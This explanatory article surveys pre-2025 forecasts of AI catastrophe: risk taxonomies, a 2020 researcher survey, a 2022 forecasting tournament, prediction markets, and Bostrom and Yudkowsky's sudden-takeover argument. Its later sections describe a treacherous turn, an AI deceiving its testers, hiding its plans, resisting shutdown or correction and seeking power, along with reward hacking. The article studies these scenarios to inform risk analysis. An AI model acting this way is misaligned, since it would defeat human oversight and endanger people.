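# Why forecasts of how and when AI might cause a catastrophe diverged before 2025

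## What was being forecast, and how the scenarios multiplied

For more than a decade, some computer scientists and philosophers have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global disaster, even human extinction. Others have thought the danger remote. In May 2023, hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence open letter that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The letter did not specify how or when AI might cause extinction, so people with very different views on both could sign it.

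Debates about AI catastrophe before 2025 often failed to separate three questions: whether AI will cause a catastrophe, by which pathway (the causal route from AI development to the disaster), and when. Suppose that two researchers in 2022 each put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. The first mainly worries that a company in the 2030s will build a system that pursues its own goals and seizes power within days. The second thinks such a takeover is very unlikely, and mainly worries about a war in the 2070s between great powers that fear each other's AI. If asked only for an overall probability, the two would seem to agree. But the first wants urgent research on how to control AI systems, while the second wants diplomacy and believes there are decades to pursue it.

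### The terms

Here, a catastrophe means an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, or roughly 800 million people today. The threshold comes from the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that the tournament asked participants about catastrophe and extinction separately. The participants were specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. Other writers set a different threshold or leave it vague. *Extinction of the human species*, a review article, notes that "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition.

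An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in 2013, and his definition includes the *premature* extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth. Humanity will presumably die out at some point whatever anyone does, which is one reason why the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects equating existential catastrophe with extinction. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also count, even if it killed few people. A disaster can also kill an enormous share of humanity without being existential. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts the toll of the Black Death at 200 million, which it equates to four billion deaths today, and humanity recovered from it.

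An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In one harmless case, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. As Hadshar (2023) recounts in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, the agent learned to earn the most points by driving in a circle, repeatedly crashing and setting itself on fire, without heading for the finish. Misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and the system may do exactly what its user asks. In a race, competition between companies or states rewards developing or deploying AI before it is safe, which can lead to harm that none of them wants.

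Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though authors set the bar at different levels. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, uses as its reference point a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Two people with different definitions could see the same system arrive and disagree about whether it was AGI.

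A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and it may be fast (days to months) or slow (years). Speed is separate from smoothness, so a takeoff without any sudden jump could still be over in months. Shah and colleagues assume that capability rises fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and research effort. They don't assume that it rises as smoothly over time, since AI systems that automate research could make those inputs grow much faster.

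### From one story to many

For a few years after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, most people in the field had its scenario in mind, in which a single misaligned system becomes far more capable than humans and takes control. According to Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom locates the danger in the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match those of the people it is meant to serve. In Adamczewski's reading, Bostrom also assumes that superintelligence will probably arrive through a discontinuous jump in one system's capabilities, and concludes that existential catastrophe is a likely result.

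The scenario depends heavily on the jump, which allows one system to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition. If progress were gradual, rival systems would be close behind. The jump also rules out learning by trial and error, because developers have no series of slightly weaker systems to practise on. It also makes a "treacherous turn" plausible, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong. Under gradual progress, less capable systems would presumably try the same deception earlier, do it badly and get caught.

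Anyone who doubted the jump therefore needed another reason to worry. By 2019 there were several. Until he attended a conference on beneficial AGI that January, the researcher Richard Ngo had thought the various arguments for AI safety were facets of one idea. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) he counted at least six serious arguments, each of which a person could accept while rejecting all the others. He admitted that the division was subjective and that the six overlapped a good deal.

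Two months later Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published *What failure looks like*, which became the best-known alternative to the takeover story. It described a slow loss of human influence to systems that pursue easily measured goals, possibly followed by a sudden breakdown once influence-seeking systems run much of society. Christiano wrote that failure would probably not look like the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI system that surprises its creators. He kept misalignment as the cause but did not assume a sudden jump in AI capability. His disagreement with the takeover story was partly about takeoff speed, since he wrote that a fast enough takeoff would move his expectations back towards the "caricature".

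Other authors instead gave up misalignment as the source of the danger. Adamczewski discusses three such risks: that people might misuse AI, that AI might make war between great powers more likely, and that competition might gradually erode what humans value. None of these depends on a jump. He thought these risks were rarely existential in scale, and that their proponents had generally argued for them in less detail than the early authors had for theirs.

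It is harder to tell whether anyone had changed their mind. One reader of Adamczewski's summary pointed out that some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI, and suggested that by 2019 the community had come to count them as members. Another reader suspected that many who worked on the jump scenario had given it less than even odds but thought it worth preparing for anyway. If so, observers who inferred researchers' forecasts from the topics they published on would have overestimated how many expected a sudden takeover.

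### Sorting the risks

Once there were several scenarios, authors began to classify them. The prevailing scheme in early 2019 divided risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where AI systems behave in unintended ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, the bad user or the faulty system, when the causal chain is often much longer. They proposed complementing this scheme with a structural perspective, which means studying how technology changes the incentives of everyone involved and how existing incentives shape the technology.

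Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. On this view, the railways contributed to the outbreak and scope of a war that resulted largely from defensive moves, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and a nuclear war could follow in which no AI system took part. Under their test, a risk is structural if changing the behaviour of one person or one engineer would not have reduced it much.

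They also applied the idea to the case of an Uber self-driving car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but later investigations showed that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off for commercial reasons. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

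In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, widened the scheme to four categories and attached a type of cause to each. Malicious use, such as engineering pandemics or mass surveillance, is intentional. The AI race is an environmental or structural cause, because competition pushes armies and companies to hand over decisions to machines. Organisational risks are accidental, and the group compared them to the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters, in which institutions with weak safety habits ran complex technology. Rogue AIs are an internal cause, because the danger lies in the system's own goals. The new scheme thus split the old accident category into laboratories that leak or mishandle a system and systems that resist control.

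In 2025, Shah and colleagues still used the same basic divisions, sorting the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They separate misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. An AI is misaligned if it gives its overseers a convincing answer it knows to be wrong. An AI running a power grid has made a mistake if it burns out a line because it didn't know maintenance was overdue. The three schemes line up roughly as follows.

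| Main source of the harm | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person who intends it | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse |
| An AI system acting against its developers' intent | Accident | Rogue AIs | Misalignment |
| Error, without hostile intent | Accident | Organisational risks | Mistakes |
| Competition and incentives | Structure | AI race | Structural risks |

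Some scenarios fit more than one category. The Uber crash could go under organisational risks or under the AI race, depending on whether one stresses the engineers' decision or the market pressure they were under. Shah and colleagues warn that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the laboratory. Christiano's sudden breakdown is also hard to classify, because he expected it to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

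Because the categories can overlap, they are hard to read as a list of rival forecasts. A forecaster who gives 3% to misuse, 3% to misalignment and 3% to war can add them up to 9% only if no single catastrophe falls under two headings. The schemes also had other purposes, so a risk's place in one doesn't indicate its probability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their approach as risk management. They ask what could go wrong, and say that some of their scenarios are much more likely than others and that some are incompatible with each other. Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy each needs. They then set aside mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from them much less likely, and structural risks, because a developer can do little about them alone.

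The variety of risks affects policy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) draws on the 2023 lists to argue that several catastrophic risks are credible and independent. For example, whoever controls an obedient AGI could seize power, and states could start a war to keep a rival from getting one. In the older scenario, solving alignment would have removed most of the danger, but a country that solved it would still face both of these risks.

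### Why the end of 2024 is a useful dividing line

Forecasters developed all these scenarios when there was little to observe, so they relied on theory, historical analogies such as the railways and Chernobyl, and small experiments. When Hadshar reviewed the evidence in October 2023, it strongly supported the claim that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, as the CoastRunners agent did, but most of the clear examples came from toy environments and none had been catastrophic. A few experiments suggested that worse could follow. In one, larger language models were more likely than smaller ones to express a wish to avoid being shut down. There was no public example of an AI system seeking power against its designers' intentions.

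Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, and several said that observed behaviour played only a small part in their concern. One guessed that their concern rested 60% on theory and 40% on examples, though they said the figures were arbitrary. None of the six was a sceptic, so the interviews show how worried researchers reasoned, but not how many others found that reasoning persuasive.

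Researchers ran more laboratory experiments the following year, but there were still almost no incidents in which a capable autonomous system did serious damage outside a test. Forecasts made up to the end of 2024 therefore show what people expected before they could revise their views in response to such incidents, and those expectations can be checked against the incidents of 2026.

The lack of incidents had done little to settle the argument. Hadshar points out that systems might begin to seek power only once they were more capable than the systems of 2023, or more consistent in pursuing goals. People who expected a later system to take over and people who expected no takeover at all would both have predicted no incidents up to that point.

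## How far the forecasts diverged

With so few incidents to learn from, the best record of what people expected is the probabilities they gave in surveys and forecasting tournaments. A 2020 survey asked AI safety researchers how an existential catastrophe from AI would come about, and a 2022 forecasting tournament asked when AI might cause a catastrophe. Neither asked both questions, so the results don't show whether, for example, people who feared a sudden takeover also expected catastrophe soonest.

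### How it would happen

In August 2020, three researchers sent an online survey to 135 people working on AI safety and governance. Some were independent, and others worked at organisations such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Seventy-five replied, and the three published a shortened version of the results in 2021. They told respondents to assume that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, and asked how likely each of five scenarios was to be the one that had happened. A sixth option covered everything else. The five, which had been the most prominent in earlier discussions, were roughly these:

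- "Superintelligence": the sudden takeover by a single hostile AI system from Bostrom's book, which leaves a future containing very little of what humans value.
- Influence-seeking systems: the breakdown in the second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, after which humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- Easily measured goals: the slow loss of control in the first part of the same essay, which permanently costs humanity some of its influence. Cases that also fitted either of the scenarios above did not count.
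- War: developments in AI aggravate a war between humans, which becomes an existential catastrophe that would not have happened without them. Humans do the damage deliberately, with nuclear, AI-enabled or other weapons.
- Misuse: one or more actors deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, other than in a war of the kind just described.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios fell between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Individual answers varied widely, though the medians for the five were similar. Of the respondents, 77% gave at least one scenario a probability of 5% or less, and about half gave 5% or less to at least two. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

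Medians can be similar across options even when individuals disagree strongly, because a median ignores how high the high answers are. Imagine six researchers who each give 75% to a different option and 5% to each of the other five. Every option then has a median of 5%, although each researcher has a clear favourite and no two share one. Something similar happened in the survey, where the six medians add up to 82.5% at most even though the options were meant to cover every case. The means, which do take account of high answers, were 15% to 18% for the five scenarios and 25% for the option covering all other cases.

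For each option, individual answers differed from the mean by an average of between 9 and 18 percentage points. That average would have been zero if everyone had agreed, and about 28 points if the respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option. On this measure, they were roughly between a third and two-thirds of the way to complete polarisation.

The first three scenarios all involve misaligned systems, and the median respondent gave them a combined 50%. Misalignment was therefore still the largest single worry in 2020, but the typical researcher assigned half of the probability to other causes. Many researchers also seem to have changed their minds since *Superintelligence*, as 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the scenario named after the book since their first year in the field. This doesn't necessarily mean they thought a sudden jump in capability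 was less likely. The survey asked what would cause the catastrophe, so a respondent who came to think that a war would probably happen first would have had to lower the takeover estimate too.

Few respondents had much confidence in their own estimates. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers selected at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). The option with the highest median estimate, "other scenarios", consisted mostly of scenarios that nobody had described publicly, so other researchers could not criticise them.

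The three researchers thought their main findings held despite the survey's limitations, but they asked readers to treat the findings cautiously and said they would do many things differently another time. The scenarios were not clearly mutually exclusive. The definition of an AI catastrophe was also a problem, because it covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented if one had been built. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but that the instructions should have made this clear and most respondents had probably not thought of them. The respondents had chosen to work on AI risk, and the survey told them to assume that a catastrophe had happened, so their answers don't show how likely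 one was.

### When it would happen

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, and so ended just before the release of ChatGPT. It had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. (A summary that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute gives these two numbers the wrong way round, although its own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.)

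*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which treats the tournament as the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, describes its format. The tournament had 59 questions. Participants first submitted forecasts alone, then superforecasters and experts debated in separate online groups. Finally, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the participants debated again before submitting new individual forecasts.

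Forecasting tournaments normally reward people whose predictions come true, but forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, and nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. For dates after 2030 the organisers instead used reciprocal scoring, which Tetlock and colleagues had set out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (March 2022). Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored higher the closer these predictions were to the others' actual forecasts. The organisers also offered prizes for good written explanations. The rationale for reciprocal scoring is that someone who can predict well-informed people's judgments on a question probably understands it. According to Hadshar, there is evidence that high scorers are also more accurate over short ranges, but it is unclear whether this holds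 over decades.

The table gives the median forecasts. "Extinction" here means that fewer than 5,000 people remain alive.

| AI causes... | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| a catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | *Experts ÷ superforecasters* | *35* | *7* | *6* |
| extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
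| extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | *Experts ÷ superforecasters* | *200* | *37* | *8* |

The experts' figures were a larger multiple of the superforecasters' for earlier dates than for later ones. This suggests that the two groups disagreed about timing as well as the total amount of risk this century, with the experts expecting trouble sooner. If they had disagreed only about the total, the multiple would have been the same at every date.

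The experts and superforecasters differed over timing much more for extinction than for catastrophe. The experts placed more than a third of the extinction risk they saw before 2100 in the years before 2050 (1.1 of 3 percentage points), while the superforecasters placed only 8% of theirs in that period. For catastrophe the shares were close, at 42% for the experts and 34% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters therefore seem to have thought that if AI killed a tenth of humanity it might well do so by mid-century, but that killing nearly everyone would take much longer. This fits an argument their teams recorded, that millions of people live in very remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. However, these shares are calculated from the medians of separate questions, so it is possible that no individual forecaster's answers fit this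 pattern.

The ratios for 2030 deserve less weight than their size suggests. The gap on catastrophe was only a third of a percentage point for 2030, but almost ten points for 2100. Very small probabilities are also hard to interpret, since a person who thinks an event practically impossible might write 0.0001% or 0.01% without intending a hundredfold difference. When the institute asked members of the public for the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100, the median was 5% among those who answered in percentages and 1 in 30 million among those who answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less prone to this effect, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities.

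In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, which removes part of the dispute about when it will come. The superforecasters who replied raised their median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, so the experts' figure went from nine times the superforecasters' to six times. When the deadline moved to 2200, the superforecasters' figure tripled to 3%, while the experts' rose only to 7%. The superforecasters therefore put about two-thirds of the risk up to 2200 after 2100, at least thirty years after AGI, while the experts put most of it before 2100. Fewer than 25 experts answered, so the exact figures could easily have been different.

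The superforecasters placed AI risk later in the century than nuclear risk. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 0.5% by 2030, fifty times their figure for AI, and at 4% by 2100, less than twice their figure for AI. Yet when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, they gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests they thought work on AI was underfunded relative to its budget at the time, though they could still have believed that nuclear risk deserved more money overall.

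### Why discussion did not narrow the gap

The organisers had hoped that months of argument would bring the two sides together. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite payments for persuading others. Measured in percentage points, experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that the stalemate is less puzzling if participants, instead of methodically weighing evidence, looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would check the answer for decades. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other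 people were.

Participants had more mundane explanations. The debate took place in written comments, mostly under anonymous usernames, and replies could take more than a week. Dropout was 51% among the experts, compared with 19% among superforecasters, so many of the people who were supposed to do the persuading left. One superforecaster who was worried about AI complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions instead of concentrating on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human-level to superhuman. He had also met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and found that many other superforecasters suspected recent progress was hype. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared soon afterwards, but most of the few participants the institute contacted again in May 2023 kept their forecasts.

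It is unclear from the reciprocal scores whether one group's forecasts should count for more. Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top-scoring fifth, who were only five people, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. The superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting each other; both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle who had often discussed forecasts together, and that alone could explain their advantage.

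The experts' forecasts also call for caution, because about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Later events have not settled the disagreement so far. After 38 questions had resolved, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported no link between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk.

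### Disagreement inside the groups

As in the 2020 survey, the medians don't show most of the disagreement. The highest superforecaster estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. A single outlier can widen such a range, so it exaggerates how far apart typical superforecasters were. But the AI experts' estimates, leaving aside two very low ones, were spread fairly evenly between about one in a thousand and near certainty, so knowing that someone was an AI expert would have been a poor guide to what that person believed. By comparison, the two groups' medians differed by only a factor of eight.

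Estimates varied more for near dates than for distant ones. The AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2030 differed by a factor of about ten billion. The 15 participants who specialised in existential risk generally came closest to agreeing about 2100, with estimates that differed by a factor of ten to a hundred, but they also disagreed widely about 2030. Part of the spread is presumably because it is hard to put numbers on tiny probabilities. It is also consistent with a real dispute about timing, since people who expect dangerous AI eventually can disagree greatly about whether it could arrive within eight years.

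Estimates from outside the tournament widen the range in both directions. Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate of a 0.0005% chance of extinction from AI by 2120, and the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of 10% for roughly the same period. The two differ partly because Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI. In a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, the median estimate was 30% for a still broader outcome, a future drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

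### Metaculus and Manifold

The tournament stopped collecting forecasts in October 2022, but online platforms have continued to collect them. One is Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and are scored for accuracy. Its *Ragnarök Question Series* began in October 2018 and uses the same threshold for a catastrophe as the tournament. In early 2025, the median forecast of such a catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, was 33%, and the middle half of forecasters ranged from 14% to 52%. If one occurred, the median chance that an AI failure would be responsible was 40% (middle half 15% to 75%). If AI did cause it, the median chance that it would kill at least 95% of humanity was 50% (middle half 15% to 87.5%).

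Multiplying the first two medians gives a 13% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, about the same as the tournament experts' 12%. The agreement may be a coincidence, since different people answered each question. The site also calculates a figure that gives more weight to forecasters with good track records. This was much lower, at 3.06% in June 2022 and 6.16% in September 2023. The unweighted figure seems to have risen from about 6% to 15% over a similar period. Both figures at least doubled in the year or so around the release of ChatGPT, whereas the tournament participants whom the institute contacted again hardly changed their forecasts.

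One of the figures has since fallen. On 21 June 2026, 468 Metaculus forecasters put the chance that AI would be to blame for a global catastrophe, if one occurred, at 25%. This does not necessarily mean they had become less worried about AI, because the forecast is for AI's share of the risk. If the overall chance of catastrophe were still 33%, the chance of one caused by AI would have dropped to about 8%. But if forecasters had become more worried about other dangers, such as nuclear war, AI's share would have fallen even if the AI risk had not changed.

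Metaculus users nearly agreed with the tournament's AI experts on the total risk of an AI catastrophe, but they expected most of that risk to come earlier than either the experts or the superforecasters did. For more than a year up to early 2025, the Metaculus median date for a catastrophe, if one happened, was between 2035 and 2037. Users thought the most likely individual years were 2027 to 2030, but a long tail of later dates made the median later. In the tournament, both superforecasters and AI experts had put more than half of the century's catastrophe risk after 2050. Some of the difference in timing must reflect the two years of AI progress between the forecasts.

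Metaculus users also thought the danger depended heavily on when AGI arrived. In early 2025 they put the existential risk at 50% if AGI came between 2025 and 2030, 29% if it came in the 2030s, 12% if it came between 2040 and 2060, and 8% if it came later in the century. Anyone who shared these estimates and expected AGI soon had reason to give a high overall probability of disaster, which is one way disagreement about timelines leads to disagreement about total risk.

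The forecasters thought smaller accidents were much more likely. Their median forecast was an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a 25% chance that one would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage.

Manifold works differently. It is a prediction market, which at that time ran largely on play money, and traders buy and sell shares whose price serves as the probability. In early 2025 its markets included these:

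| Event | Deadline | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI disaster kills at least 1,000 people | before 2029 | 55% |
| AI disaster kills at least 10,000 people | before 2029 | 56% |
| AI disaster kills a million people or does $100 billion of damage | before 2030 | 32% |
| AI disaster kills a million people or does $1 trillion of damage | before 2070 | 44% |
| AI wipes out humanity | before 2030 | 5% in one market, 13% in another |
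| AI wipes out humanity | before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 | 12% to 13% in each |

These probabilities can't all be right. Any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so the higher death toll cannot be more likely than the lower one. The extinction markets are even stranger because, taken at face value, the 13% market for 2030 and the later markets imply that AI will either wipe out humanity within five years or almost certainly never do so. The tournament's superforecasters believed nearly the opposite, putting most of their extinction risk after 2050.

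Probably not many traders held that view. Most of the markets on disasters of different sizes had fewer than 15 traders, so one person's bet could move the price a long way, and few people will tie up their stake for decades to correct a price for 2150. A correct bet on extinction also pays nothing, because nobody is left to collect, which pushes the price down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction very likely, designed the 13% market to avoid this problem. It cancels in 2027, before anyone knows the answer, and returns the stakes, so traders can profit only by predicting how the price will move before then. This removes the penalty for betting on extinction but makes the price partly a forecast of other traders' opinions. The market may also have attracted traders who share Yudkowsky's views, which could explain why its price was so much higher than that of the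 5% market on the same event.

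## The view that a misaligned AI would take over suddenly

Yudkowsky and Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop the argument that a single AI system would take over suddenly. Yudkowsky's belief that AI will probably cause human extinction rests on this argument.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Humanity's fate would likewise depend on a machine much cleverer than humans, though humans have the advantage of building it. Bostrom warns that many points in the book are probably wrong. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much less tentative in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He writes that he would settle for a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, and that researchers are not on course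 to achieve even that.

### How the takeover would happen

The argument begins with the claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, add that nearly every goal gives a system reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and become more capable. An AI whose only goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, would have reason to acquire the resources that people live on, and would expect people to object.

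Such a system poses little danger while it is weaker than the people around it, so anyone who predicts a sudden takeover must also explain why its capability would jump. Muehlhauser and Bostrom give two reasons. The first is "computing overhang". If the algorithms for human-like intelligence take a long time to find while computers keep getting cheaper, there could be enough hardware by then to run more AIs than there are people, each perhaps thousands of times faster than a human mind. The second is recursive self-improvement. Once an AI is as good as its makers at designing AI, it can improve the ability it uses to make improvements. The resulting runaway growth is called an intelligence explosion.

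Whether growth would run away depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Bostrom expresses the speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI does most of the work itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, and even faster if recalcitrance falls. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and the system improves at a steady pace, with no explosion. Those who expect an explosion see no reason for progress to stall at the human level. Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about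 a day of playing against itself.

Developers would presumably test a system as it improved, but Bostrom thinks the tests could mislead them. In his hypothetical example, driverless trucks and military drones have occasional fatal accidents, which become rarer as the systems get smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a general AI in a closed test environment, where it behaves better and better until they let it out. It then makes its treacherous turn. Bostrom concludes that greater intelligence makes an AI safer only up to a point, after which it makes the AI more dangerous.

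Even perfect test results would be limited evidence against a treacherous turn. Suppose developers initially think there is a 50% chance that their AI is safe, a 40% chance that it is unsafe in ways that tests will reveal, and a 10% chance that it is unsafe but will behave well in every test. If it passes every test, the chance that it is safe rises to 83%, but the chance that it is deceptive also rises, from 10% to 17%. More tests of the same kind would not lower that figure.

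The AI must also be able to defeat everyone else, including rival AI projects. According to *Superintelligence*, a system that became strongly superintelligent only months before its rivals could have a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom expected growth to accelerate once an AI was driving its own improvement, so the leader might gain this advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast".

After that there would be no second attempt, because the AI would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its goals. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all the danger comes from the lack of a second attempt. In *AGI Ruin*, he expects that people could solve alignment within a century if they had unlimited retries. But developers can safely practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and their methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

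### Where the AI's goal comes from

In the best-known version of the scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the AI pursues an objective that its developers specified badly. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and make money. Later the AI realises that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would please him more reliably, and it may conceal the idea until nobody can stop it. The CoastRunners agent, which drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, was a harmless case of the same problem.

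In a second version, training gives the AI a goal that nobody chose. Developers adjust a modern AI's internal parameters until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky's main evidence in *AGI Ruin* is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped humans pass on their genes, but people do not pursue that as a goal, and they invented contraception once they were clever enough.

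Better-written objectives might prevent the first kind of failure but not the second. To rule out the second, developers would need a way to find out the system's goals, which they can't learn from its behaviour if it is deceiving them. The takeover might look much the same in both cases, because either kind of AI would have reason to seek power.

Yudkowsky accepts that evolution is only one example, but he gives it great weight because it is the only known case in which an optimisation process produced general intelligence. He expects critics to reply that AI training passes on information about its objective more efficiently than natural selection does. He treats this reply as a rationalisation but doesn't explain why the difference wouldn't matter.

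By 2022 other researchers had described in more detail how training might go wrong. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises an account by Ajeya Cotra in which a company uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on many tasks. Alex learns that it is an AI in training and what its evaluators like to see, so it behaves well. The company then uses many copies of Alex to automate research, and the copies seek power once human control weakens. The review describes this as a strong case under "pessimistic (but not implausible) assumptions", including that the company takes only basic precautions.

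The same review covers an account by Ngo, who asked which goals training would reinforce most widely. Some, such as honesty, are what developers want. Others are ways of cheating, such as sounding persuasive, or generally useful strategies, such as gaining resources. He argued that a system that understood its own training could pursue the unwanted goals without its overseers noticing. The reviewers objected that he did not clearly justify the three phases of training he described, or their order.

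### Confidence about the outcome but not the date

Bostrom and Yudkowsky could hold that superintelligence would probably be disastrous without claiming to know when it would arrive. Bostrom wrote that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close, and said only that superintelligence was somewhat likely to arrive this century.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even inventors are bad at predicting when their own inventions will arrive. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky concludes that people can sometimes predict what an invention will lead to, but can rarely predict when it will arrive more than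 a year or two ahead.

Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two replied. One predicted that AI would not reach 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in language on which the best score was then 50% to 60%. A new method soon scored up to 70%. The prediction had not failed when Yudkowsky wrote, but he thought that people who struggled to say what AI could not do in two years should not be confident about what it could not do in ten.

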